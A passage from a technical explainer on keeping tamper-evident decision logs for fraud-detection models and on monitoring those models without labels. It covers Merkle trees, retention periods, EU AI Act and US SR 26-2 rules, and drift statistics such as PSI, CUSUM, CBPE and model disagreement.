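3. Combine those two results. This gives 242, which is the root of the tree.

The issuer sends the root, 242, to the auditor. If the clerk then changes 91 to 19, the second entry's hash becomes 719, the first pair's hash becomes 864 and the root becomes 738. The auditor can tell that something has changed because the new root doesn't match 242.

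To prove that the second entry is unaltered, the issuer supplies that entry and two hashes, 735 and 690. The auditor calculates 791 from the entry, combines 735 with 791 to get 936, and combines 936 with 690 to get 242. The issuer doesn't have to share any other payment. Each additional level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so a proof for one payment among 1,000,000 needs only 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256. The public logs that web browsers use to check website certificates are also Merkle trees.

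A Merkle tree also helps to locate an alteration if the issuer has a backup of the tree. Staff compare the hash of one half with the backup to see which half was altered, then repeat the check within that half. Finding one altered payment among a million takes about 20 comparisons. A small organisation that checks its whole log every night may not need a Merkle tree, and a hash chain is easier to build.

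### False inputs and missing entries

Neither structure can show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. In the Shanghai tax fraud, a tamper-evident log would have preserved the false picture, the face match and the approval. Managers may treat an unbroken chain as a sign that the decisions were sound, when it only rules out later editing.

The stored input can still be useful after something else exposes the fraud. Tax officials who discover that an invoice is false can examine the original video from the identity check behind it for signs of manipulation, which they couldn't do if the system had kept only the word "match".

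An intact chain can also omit decisions. If logging stops for ten minutes because of a crash or an intruder, the entries before and after the gap still link together correctly. The issuer can find such gaps by comparing its log with an external count of payments. If the card network delivered 1,000,000 payments in March and the log contains 999,400, 600 records are missing.

An intruder who controls the scoring software could write a false entry from the start, for example by storing a low score for a payment that the model scored at 0.91. Rerunning the model on the recorded features would expose the false score, unless the intruder had also invented features to fit it. Comparing the raw message with the card network's copy might then reveal the invented features, at least for features such as the amount and the shop.

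### Access and separate storage

The scoring software should be able to add decisions to the log but not change or delete them. The complaints system should only be able to add labels. If each system signs its entries with its own cryptographic key, someone who breaks into the complaints system can't forge a decision. Investigators need to read the log, while developers can often work with a copy without card numbers. Few people should see the scores and features together, because an attacker could use them to learn how to evade the model.

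The log belongs on separate machines, under administrators who don't run the model. The thieves who robbed Binance worked through its engineers' computers, and an intruder with that access could delete any log the engineers could. If the invented issuer sends its latest root to an outside auditor every hour, an intruder who controls the log can rewrite at most about the last hour of entries, or roughly 1,350 payments, without being detected.

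Access to the model file needs to be logged too. Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series*, a set of posts by a security researcher, considers an attacker who replaces a model with a tampered version and then denies it. The researcher used auditd, a standard Linux tool, to record access to a demonstration model's file, then copied the file as a test. The resulting log entry included the time, the program and the account. The post recommends sending such entries to another machine before an attacker can delete them.

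Such monitoring can easily fall short. The entry in that test named the account "ubuntu", a standard account on many Linux machines, so it wouldn't identify a person if several people shared the login. The command printed in the post misspells the name of the model's folder, so anyone who copied it exactly would not be monitoring the model. After setting up the log, an organisation should touch the file and check that an entry appears.

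### How long to keep the records

Records have to last longer than the longest label delay plus the time needed to investigate. The invented issuer's last fraud reports arrive 120 days after a payment, and acting on them takes another 41 days, for a total of 161. If a deception began 90 days before that payment, the first affected records will be 251 days old when the issuer acts. Staff may also want records from before the deception began.

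Keeping the records for thirteen months would be reasonable for this issuer. It leaves extra time for slow investigations and lets analysts compare a month with the same month a year earlier, which helps to separate an attack from seasonal drift.

Storing payment records costs little. If each record is 5 kilobytes, the issuer adds 5 gigabytes a month and holds 65 gigabytes after 13 months. At an assumed price of 3 cents per gigabyte a month, that costs about $2 a month, far less than one missed fraud. Backups and staff time will cost more than the storage. Video costs much more to store. A company that made 1,000,000 identity checks a month and kept 20 megabytes of video for each would hold 260,000 gigabytes after 13 months, which would cost $7,800 a month at the same price. It might reasonably delete most videos after the usual label delay and keep the features, the score and the hash for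 longer.

Privacy is a better reason than cost to limit the records. A year of payments can reveal where a customer lives, travels and receives medical treatment, and anyone who stole the log would have all of this information. EU data-protection law also requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. The issuer should be able to explain why it chose 13 months, and should have a firm deletion date.

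Nobody can remove anything from the log, so the usual way to allow deletion of personal data is to keep the data outside the log and put only its hash inside. Staff can then delete the data without breaking the chain. But a plain hash of a card number gives little protection, because a computer can try every possible number. A 16-digit number typically begins with at least six digits that identify the issuer and ends with a check digit, which leaves no more than a billion possibilities. Adding a long random value to the data before hashing prevents this search, as long as the issuer stores that value with the personal data and deletes both together.

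### The EU rules on logs

The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, and many fraud and security models fall outside that class. Annex III of the Act lists judging whether a person is creditworthy as a high-risk use, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) restate this exception. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte reads it as covering systems whose main purpose is to find fraud from patterns and anomalies. An issuer that reused its fraud score to decide who gets a loan could therefore lose the exception.

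The exception doesn't cover every kind of fraud. The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes the example of a system that searches sickness benefit claims for signs of fraud and passes suspicious ones to an official. The Commission treats this system as high-risk even though the official makes the decision, because the flag can delay or prevent a payment that someone needs.

Annex III also excludes one-to-one identity verification, whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The draft guidelines give the example of a border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport chip. If the gate also searches a criminal database for the face, it becomes a remote biometric identification system, which is high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, among products that protect critical infrastructure, the guidelines leave out those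 intended only for cybersecurity.

| System | High-risk under the Act and the draft guidelines? |
|---|---|
| A card issuer's payment-fraud model | No |
| A model that rates people's creditworthiness | Yes |
| A model that flags suspicious benefit claims for a public authority | Yes |
| A one-to-one face check | No |
| A border face check that also searches a criminal database | Yes |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't specifically require the log to include features, scores or model versions, so a log could arguably comply without containing enough detail to reproduce a decision.

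For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires the log to contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. But someone who evades recognition produces no match, so this minimum doesn't require the operator to keep the picture that would show how they did it.

Article 19 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both articles also require the period to suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires. Labels for card fraud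 can take up to six months to arrive, so deleting records at the six-month minimum would leave almost no time to investigate the cases labelled last.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which would include the model that flags benefit claims, have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

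### The US guidance for banks

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models, SR 11-7 from 2011, with a new letter, SR 26-2. It comes from the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. But the Federal Reserve adds in a footnote that regulators may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk.

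SR 26-2 describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes as part of sound validation. A bank can't do that for past decisions unless it has kept the scores and matched them with labels. SR 26-2 doesn't list the fields a decision record should contain or set a minimum retention period.

The guidance covers conventional machine-learning models, including those that score card payments. It excludes simple fixed rules, generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. A bank that uses a large language model to judge customers' disputes must therefore use its general risk controls to decide for itself what records to keep. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced plans to ask banks and others for information about the use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

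## Watching inputs, scores and decision counts for change

Monitoring without labels compares the recent features, scores and actions in an issuer's stored decision records with those from a reference period when the issuer believes the model was working well. It costs little and can start on the day of a payment, long before a customer complains. But missed frauds can double while the features, scores and actions barely change, so this monitoring can fail to detect the increase.

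### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) is the most widely used measure of this kind in credit scoring, according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The issuer sorts payments into bins, such as ranges of the score, and compares each bin's share of payments with its share in the reference period:

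PSI = the sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another. PSI is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. *Metric Hub* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb, that a PSI below 0.1 is a very slight change and one above 0.2 is significant. Some banks use 0.25 instead of 0.2.

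PSI works well for large changes. If the share of payments from devices new to the customer jumps from 5% to 20%, the PSI is 0.23, which is enough for an alarm. The cause might be a broken device database or a large attack, and either would deserve a quick look.

It works badly for the deception in the running example. With two bins, blocked and approved, the calculation is:

| Bin | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
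|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 1.0% | 0.9% | −0.001 | −0.1054 | 0.000105 |
| Approved | 99.0% | 99.1% | +0.001 | +0.0010 | 0.000001 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.000106 |

The alarm level of 0.2 is almost 1,900 times higher, so no alarm sounds even though missed frauds have doubled. If the model blocked only one payment all month, the PSI would still be just 0.092. (If it blocked none, the PSI would be infinite, because the formula would contain the logarithm of zero.) More bins don't necessarily help. If the issuer used ten score ranges with a tenth of the payments in each, and the 1,000 frauds moved from the top range to the bottom one, the PSI would be only 0.00002.

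The usual cut-offs also ignore the number of payments. A PSI of 0.01 could easily be chance in a sample of 500 payments, but not in a million. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe work showing that a rescaled PSI follows a known statistical distribution, and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives a standard error for it. The issuer can use either result to replace the cut-offs with a statistical test. With two bins and 1,000,000 payments, chance alone would push the PSI above about 0.000004 in only 5% of months, and the PSI for the month when the model was deceived is far above that level.

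Many harmless months also exceed the new limit. The blocked share only has to rise from 1.00% to 1.02%, and a holiday weekend could cause that. With this much data, a test can detect changes that are too small to matter.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic needs no bins. For every possible score, the issuer calculates the share of payments at or below it in the reference period and in the new month. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It requires values with a natural order, so it suits scores and amounts but not shop types, for which PSI is easier to use.

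Large samples cause the same problem here. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example with 100,000 customers, of whom 50% were men in the reference period and 50.5% at the review. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would occur by chance only 0.15% of the time. A KS test would therefore indicate a change, though few bankers would consider it important.

The KS test can also miss the deception. It has poor sensitivity in the tails of a distribution (Mason and Schuenemeyer, 1983, *A Modified Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test Sensitive to Tail Alternatives*), and blocked payments are the top 1% of scores. When 1,000 frauds out of 1,000,000 payments move from above the threshold to below it, the largest gap is 0.001. That is below the usual 5% limit for a million payments, which is about 0.0014 even if the issuer treats the reference distribution as exact. Moscovich-Eiger, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013),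 in *The Calibrated Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test*, study a version that is more sensitive in the tails.

A simpler measure described by Du Pisanie and colleagues, the largest relative change in any bin, suits this case better. The issuer's blocked share falls by a tenth, so the result is 10%, which would trigger an alarm if a manager had set the limit at 5%. But small bins fluctuate more in relative terms, so the issuer shouldn't include many of them.

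Staff should apply these measures to the features as well as the scores. Changes in two features can offset each other and leave the scores much as they were. For example, payments might look riskier because amounts have risen, but safer because more of them come from familiar devices.

### Adding up small daily shortfalls

The issuer has a new count of blocked payments every day, so it can detect a change sooner than a monthly comparison would allow. In the example, the daily average falls from 333 to 300. A single day with 300 blocks is not unusual, but two weeks of such days would be. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the daily shortfalls and signals a change when the total passes a set limit. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart* (Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page. Factories have used it to monitor production.

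To detect a fall, the issuer starts the sum at zero and updates it each day:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + 333 − allowance − today's blocks)

The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up in the sum. The usual choice is half the shift the issuer wants to detect, here half of 33, or 16.5. A day therefore adds to the sum only if it has fewer than 316.5 blocks. Because the sum can't go below zero, a run of days with many blocks doesn't hide a later fall.

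An alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a chosen number of standard deviations, which measure how much the daily count typically varies. If the daily count of blocks varies only by chance, it follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average, about 18 here. An alarm set at five standard deviations therefore sounds when the sum exceeds 91. The table shows invented data for eight days, with the deception starting on day 3.

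| Day | Blocks | 316.5 − blocks | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 341 | −24.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 322 | −5.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 296 | +20.5 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 309 | +7.5 | 28 |
| 5 | 287 | +29.5 | 57.5 |
| 6 | 318 | −1.5 | 56 |
| 7 | 291 | +25.5 | 81.5 |
| 8 | 299 | +17.5 | 99 (alarm) |

None of these days would have raised an alarm on its own. A common limit for a single day is three standard deviations below the average, or about 278 blocks, and every count in the table is higher.

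Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use an approximation by Siegmund for the average time until an alarm:

average days = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) ÷ (2Δ²)

In this formula, Δ is the actual shift minus the allowance, both in standard deviations, and *b* is the alarm level plus 1.166. If blocks vary only by chance, the actual shift is 1.83 standard deviations and Δ is 0.91. With an alarm level of 5, detection takes about 6 days on average. With the actual shift set to zero, the formula gives an average of more than a century between false alarms.

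These figures are too optimistic for a real issuer, because people shop more before holidays and less on some weekdays, and one gang can cause a hundred blocks in an afternoon. If daily variation is three times what chance alone would produce, the standard deviation is 55 and the shift is only 0.61 standard deviations. Detection then takes about 15 days, with a false alarm about every 200 days. A limit on single days that gave false alarms equally often would take about 41 days to detect the fall.

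The issuer can have fewer false alarms if it accepts slower detection. For the larger variation, the formula gives:

| Alarm level, in standard deviations | Average days to detect the deception | Average days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 103 |
| 5 | 15 | 205 |
| 6 | 18 | 394 |
| 8 | 25 | 1,393 |

Comparing costs can help the issuer choose between these levels. Raising the level from 5 to 6 delays detection by about three days, which costs roughly $21,000 per deception. If the issuer expects one deception every two years, that is about $11,000 a year. The higher level also produces 0.9 fewer false alarms a year, so it is worthwhile if investigating a false alarm costs more than about $12,500.

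Setting the alarm limit depends on knowing how much the counts normally vary. If the issuer assumes that blocks vary only by chance when the true variation is three times larger, it sets the alarm at 91 blocks instead of 274 and gets a false alarm about every 16 days. Staff would probably soon stop taking the chart seriously. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, shows in a simulation that a standard estimate of the variation is too low half the time, which makes the limits too narrow. It recommends setting wider limits. The issuer can also reduce the variation, for example by comparing each Monday with earlier Mondays.

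A smaller deception may not show up on the chart. If attackers got only 100 more frauds a month past the model, costing the issuer $20,000 a month, daily blocks would fall by about three. The same chart would take 136 days on average to raise an alarm. That is not much less than the 205 days between false alarms, so staff would have little reason to believe it.

An alarm on the chart can mean either a deception or a month with less fraud, because blocks fall equally in both cases. Early complaints distinguish the two, since they rise under a deception and fall when there is less fraud. They arrive at about the same time as the alarm, so it makes sense to look at both together.

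### Splitting the counts by shop, device or region

Attackers often find one weakness and use it repeatedly, so the effect may be concentrated in one kind of shop, one model of phone or one region. Suppose all 1,000 additional missed frauds are at online electronics shops, where the issuer normally blocks 40 payments a day. Blocks there would drop to about 7 a day. This fall of 33 is a tenth of the issuer's total daily blocks but more than four-fifths of the blocks at these shops. It is much easier to see in the count for these shops alone, which varies less than the total.

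PSI is a poor guide even here. If these shops receive 20,000 payments a month, the share of payments blocked falls from 6% to 1%, but the PSI is only 0.09.

Splitting the counts by segment multiplies false alarms. If the issuer runs 50 charts and each gives a false alarm about every 200 days, staff will face one about every four days, assuming the segments vary independently. For the overall rate to return to one every 200 days, each chart must average 10,000 days between false alarms. That requires raising the alarm level from 5 standard deviations to about 11.

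With that stricter level, and daily variation again three times larger than chance, the electronics chart would detect the fall in about eight days, while the chart of all blocks would take 15. But if the deception were spread evenly over the 50 segments, each would lose less than one block a day, and the separate charts would be nearly useless. The issuer should therefore keep the overall chart as well.

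An analyst who searches hundreds of combinations of shop, device and region will find some with a striking fall, even in an ordinary month. It is safer to choose most segments before seeing the data and to check a fall found in any other segment against the following week's payments.

Checking every day also makes false alarms more likely. If the issuer runs a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm on 30 independent days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reviews tests that remain valid however often someone looks at the results.

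One such test is an imaginary bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The stake starts at 1. Each day, the issuer multiplies it by the probability of that day's count if the average is 300 blocks, divided by its probability if the average is 333. If blocks vary only by chance, a count of 300 multiplies the stake by more than five, and a count of 333 multiplies it by about 0.17. By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The issuer can therefore check every hour and stop at any time without increasing that chance.

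This guarantee makes detection slower. Two days with 300 blocks are enough to push a new stake past 20, but ten ordinary days shrink the stake so much that a deception starting afterwards would need about 12 days to push it past 20. A CUSUM chart avoids this loss because its sum never falls below zero, but it will eventually give a false alarm.

### An experiment with known changes

To find out which changes such monitors detect, Solozobov used a public dataset of 590,540 online payments over 182 days, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. The first 30 days served to train a simple model, a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Solozobov then altered the next five 30-day periods in three ways:

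- Random noise in three features, which grew from one period to the next.
- Random noise together with false labels.
- False labels alone, with more and more frauds relabelled as genuine until the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2%.

Three kinds of monitor ran on the data without using labels. One compared the scores with those from the first period, another compared 52 features, and the third tracked the model's uncertainty. Solozobov combined their readings with the age and number of available labels into a single index, and counted a change as detected if the index fell more than 0.05 below its value for the unaltered data.

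The table also gives the model's F1 in the last period. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of frauds the model flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

| What Solozobov altered | Periods with a detected change | F1 in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.142 |
| Inputs | 5 of 5 | 0.123 |
| Inputs and labels | 5 of 5 | 0.041 |
| Labels | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

The monitors thus detected every change in the inputs but missed every change in the relation between inputs and fraud when the inputs stayed the same. Their strongest warning was about the least harmful change. In the first altered period, noise raised the PSI of the features to more than 50 times the alarm level but had almost no effect on the model's F1, which was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it. In the last period, false labels alone brought the measured F1 close to zero, and every monitor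 gave the same reading as on the unaltered data.

Because the noise was so strong, the perfect result for changed inputs is weak evidence that subtle attacks would be detected. The score monitor was much less sensitive than the feature monitor. Solozobov's figures imply that the PSI of the scores was about 0.08 in the first period with noise, compared with 0.07 without, and passed 0.2 only in the fourth, so an issuer that watched only its scores would have taken months to notice the change.

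The zero for changed labels was certain because Solozobov altered only the labels, which the monitors didn't read. It confirms that the software worked but doesn't measure how often real attackers leave the inputs unchanged. Relabelling frauds as genuine also isn't much like evasion, because it makes the model's correct flags count as wrong, whereas evasion causes the model to approve more fraudulent payments.

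The model was also weak. Its F1 in the first period was only 0.133, compared with about 0.05 for flagging every payment. A bank's model would probably be much more accurate and respond to combinations of features that logistic regression ignores, so its scores and uncertainty might react differently when the inputs change. The experiment did not test this, or other possible monitors such as disagreement between several models.

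An issuer can't use Solozobov's method of counting detections because it has no unaltered copy of the same month. It has to compare this month with an earlier one, and the two will differ even if nobody has tampered with the inputs. A second study, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), applied four monitors to 1.37 million loans. Solozobov trained the model on loans from 2008 and never updated it. From 2012 onwards, all four monitors exceeded their limits every year before Solozobov had altered anything. The combined alarm was already at its maximum, so adding noise to the inputs couldn't raise it.

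An issuer could avoid permanent alarms by comparing each month with the previous one, but a patient attacker could exploit this. If blocks start at 10,000 a month and fall by 1% a month, each drop is only about 100 payments, no larger than the typical chance variation in a total of that size. After ten months, the model would be blocking almost 1,000 fewer payments a month. It would be sensible to compare each month with both the previous month and a fixed period, and to record the reason whenever staff change the fixed period.

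### Why some deceptions leave nothing to measure

A better model or a more sensitive monitor would not have changed Solozobov's result for constant inputs. A monitor without labels calculates its reading from the features, or from scores that the model calculates from the same features. If the distribution of the features stays the same, so does the distribution of everything calculated from them, however much the share of fraud among payments with those features changes.

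For example, suppose thieves keep making their usual clumsy attempts and also make 1,000 payments that closely copy customers' habits. In the same month, genuine customers happen to make 1,000 fewer payments of that kind.

| | Ordinary month | Month with imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that look ordinary, all approved | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Payments that look suspicious, all blocked | 10,000 | 10,000 |
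| Frauds among the approved payments | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Frauds among the blocked payments | 4,000 | 4,000 |

A monitor without labels can use only the first two rows, which are identical, so collecting ten times as much data wouldn't help. PSI and KS are zero, and the CUSUM chart stays flat because the model blocks as many payments as before.

Real attackers rarely match the inputs so exactly. A thousand imitations may come from a few devices or favour goods that are easy to resell, and a chart for the right segment might show this. But an imperfect match can still defeat a monitor, because 1,000 payments among 990,000 can easily disappear in normal variation. In a simulation of a mental-health classifier, *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) found that precision, the share of positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 without a reliable signal from any of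 the monitors. Attackers can also target the monitor itself, as Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) demonstrated with modified malware in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*.

The limit applies only to the data the monitor receives. A thief who copies a customer's usual amounts, shops and hours may still type differently or hold the phone at another angle. If the issuer starts to record such details, payments that used to look identical may separate into two groups, even if the model never uses the new data. The thief then has to imitate those details too, and may not know the issuer is recording them.

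## Estimating errors before outcomes are known

A chart of blocked payments can show that something has changed, but not how many frauds the model now misses. To estimate that number before complaints arrive, the issuer can add up the model's own scores, compare its decisions with those of a different model, or train another model to predict its errors. Researchers developed these methods mainly for models that lose accuracy as ordinary data change over time, and the methods often work well for that purpose. Errors caused by deception are harder to estimate, because a fraud whose recorded data match a genuine payment's will get the same estimate as that payment.

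### Adding up the scores

If 1,000 approved payments each have a 0.2% chance of being fraudulent, about two are frauds, although nobody knows which. If every score is a true probability, the issuer can add up the scores of all its approved payments to get the expected number of missed frauds.

Raw scores are rarely probabilities. The hypothetical issuer blocks payments that score above 0.80, yet only 40% of those payments are frauds. It therefore has to calibrate the scores by replacing each one with the share of frauds among past payments with similar scores. If 15% of past payments with scores near 0.78 were frauds, a new payment that scores 0.78 gets a calibrated score of 0.15. The issuer uses the calibrated scores only to estimate errors and still uses the raw scores to decide which payments to block.

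Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, proved that a model's average confidence in its decisions is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy if the scores are calibrated. Accuracy is of little use when fraud is rare, so Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, extended the idea to other measures and called it confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE):

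| Estimate | Calculation from calibrated scores | Ordinary month |
|---|---|---|
| Missed frauds | Sum over approved payments | 1,000 |
| Frauds caught | Sum over blocked payments | 4,000 |
| Wrong blocks | Payments blocked − frauds caught | 6,000 |
| Share of fraud caught | Frauds caught ÷ (frauds caught + missed frauds) | 80% |

CBPE can account for some kinds of drift. Suppose that in summer 50,000 payments move from domestic shops, where the calibrated score is 0.001, to foreign shops, where it is 0.005. The estimate of missed frauds rises by 200, which is correct as long as fraud at those foreign shops is as common as before.

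In the month when the model is deceived, attackers alter 1,000 frauds so that their calibrated scores fall from 0.9 to 0.001. The model approves all 1,000, but they add only 1 to the predicted number of missed frauds.

| | Ordinary month | Deceived month, estimated | Deceived month, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed frauds | 1,000 | 1,001 | 2,000 |
| Frauds caught | 4,000 | 3,100 | 3,000 |
| Total fraud | 5,000 | 4,101 | 5,000 |
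| Wrong blocks | 6,000 | 5,900 | 6,000 |
| All errors | 7,000 | 6,901 | 8,000 |
| Share of fraud caught | 80% | 76% | 60% |

The estimated number of errors falls by 99 while the true number rises by 1,000, so the model wrongly appears to improve. The estimated share of fraud caught falls slightly, but it would fall about as much in the month with less fraud, when the true share stays at 80%.

CBPE can put a range around its estimate by treating each payment as an independent event, with the calibrated score as its chance of fraud, and calculating how much the total could vary. For the deceived month, the 95% range is roughly 940 to 1,060 missed frauds, far below the true figure of 2,000. The range doesn't help here because it accounts for random variation but not for errors in the scores.

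CBPE also depended on calibration in the published tests. Kivimäki and colleagues tried it on eight public datasets, in batches of 500 cases. When the cases came from the same source as the training data, the estimated accuracy was off by less than half a percentage point on average. On data from an online tutoring platform, a change of source cut the model's true accuracy from 94% to 59%. The model's scores were no longer calibrated, and the estimate was off by about 32 percentage points.

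*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) presents an improved method called PAPE, which recalibrates the scores for the current mix of payments. PAPE first trains a classifier to tell old payments from new ones. The more an old payment resembles the new ones, the more weight it gets. For example, with equal numbers of old and new payments, an old payment that the classifier gives a 75% chance of being new gets a weight of 3 (0.75 ÷ 0.25). PAPE then repeats the calibration with these weights and adds up the scores as before.

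The researchers compared PAPE with other methods on US census data, using 959 combinations of dataset and model. They measured each method's error in units of the ordinary chance variation between batches of 2,000 cases. For F1, the average error was 0.90 units for PAPE, 1.03 for CBPE, and 2.53 for assuming that nothing had changed since the last test. Both methods are therefore considerably more accurate than that assumption when only the mix of inputs changes.

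Recalibration doesn't expose the imitations, though. PAPE gives more weight to the old payments that resemble them, but nearly all of those were genuine, so the calibrated score stays near 0.001. Białek and colleagues state that PAPE won't work when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Kivimäki and colleagues consider such changes typical of fraud detection and offer no guarantee for CBPE when they occur. According to Solozobov, CBPE usually overestimates performance then.

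Adding up scores can still reveal a clumsy deception. If the attackers had lowered the calibrated scores only to 0.15, just enough for approval, the 1,000 frauds would have added 150 to the predicted misses, a 15% rise that is noticeable in a total this large. The phishing pages that only partly fooled a commercial detector would similarly have raised its predicted misses, because it gave them intermediate scores.

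### Comparing the model with a different one

When two models disagree about whether to block a payment, exactly one of them is wrong. The issuer can count these disagreements on the day of the payment, and a rise in them is reason to suspect that one of the models has got worse.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed a monitor of this kind called D3M, which creates the other models itself:

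1. Train a neural network whose last layer has a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. Each draw from that range gives a slightly different version of the model.
2. Take random batches of data from a period when the model worked well. For each batch, record the highest share of decisions on which any version differs from the main model.
3. Calculate the same figure for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it is higher than, say, 95% of the recorded ones.

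In tests on heart-disease records, images and hospital admissions, D3M detected harmful changes about as well as competing methods and raised few false alarms over harmless ones. That would be an advantage over PSI, which reacts to both. But the tests didn't include an attacker. All the versions use the same features and learn from the same labels, so they would probably agree in classifying a fraud that copies the cardholder's habits as legitimate.

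Choosing a different algorithm doesn't necessarily solve this. Li, Sarna and Lin, researchers at two insurers, trained several kinds of model on the same Californian house prices (*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, 2025). Every pair of models had positively correlated errors. For three quite different algorithms, the correlations were above 0.7 (1 is a perfect correlation). The researchers also trained eight models with one algorithm, removing a different feature from each, and still found moderate to strong correlations. On a set of small photographs, some pairs of dissimilar algorithms had only weakly correlated errors, so changing the algorithm sometimes helps.

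Language models from different companies also make similar mistakes, so if an issuer uses one to judge disputes and another to check it, the second may miss the first's errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time in one collection of tests and 60% in another. The overlap was larger between more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

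Shared mistakes also spoil attempts to calculate how many frauds both models miss. Biologists estimate the fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For two fraud models, the equivalent is:

estimated total fraud = frauds caught by the first × frauds caught by the second ÷ frauds caught by both

This requires investigators to confirm the frauds that each model flags. The table assumes an ordinary month with 5,000 frauds, of which each model catches 4,000.

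| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both models catch the fraud | 3,200 | 3,900 |
| Only the first catches it | 800 | 100 |
| Only the second catches it | 800 | 100 |
| Neither catches it | 200 | 900 |
| Estimated total fraud | 5,000 | 4,103 |
| Estimated misses by the first model | 1,000 | 103 |

The estimate is exactly right if the two models make mistakes independently. But if they mostly make the same mistakes, the issuer would take their close agreement as a sign that both are good, and would conclude that its model misses about 100 frauds a month when it actually misses 1,000.

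A related method needs no investigators. The issuer splits its payments into two groups with different fraud rates and counts how often each combination of the two models' decisions occurs in each group. This gives six independent numbers, enough to solve for six unknowns: the fraud rate in each group, and each model's rates of missed attacks and wrong blocks. The method assumes that the models make mistakes independently of each other and have the same error rates in both groups.

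*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applied this method to census records. The two models used different algorithms and different columns, yet none of the 95% ranges for their four error rates contained the true value. On another dataset, the ranges contained the true error rates but not the true share of positive cases in either group. Using models with separate columns is evidently not enough to make the results dependable, even without an attacker.

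The second model would be better if it used data that the attacker doesn't control. A thief who pays in a shop with a copied card can choose the amount and the time, but usually can't move the cardholder's phone. If the cardholder lets the bank's app report the phone's location, the second model can check whether the phone was near the shop.

Suppose that in an ordinary month this second model flags 5,000 payments that the main model approves, most of them harmless. If it also flags 400 of the 1,000 additional frauds, the count rises to 5,400. Such a count typically varies by about 70 by chance, so the rise would be noticeable. A second model that used only the amount, shop and time might flag hardly any of the additional frauds. The phone's position is little help in checking online purchases, and some customers will refuse to share it.

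If both models learn from the false "genuine" labels that the invented issuer's 30-day rule creates, both will learn to approve payments like the mislabeled ones, even if they use different features. The issuer could train the second model only on older payments with complete labels, but that model would then learn about new kinds of fraud later.

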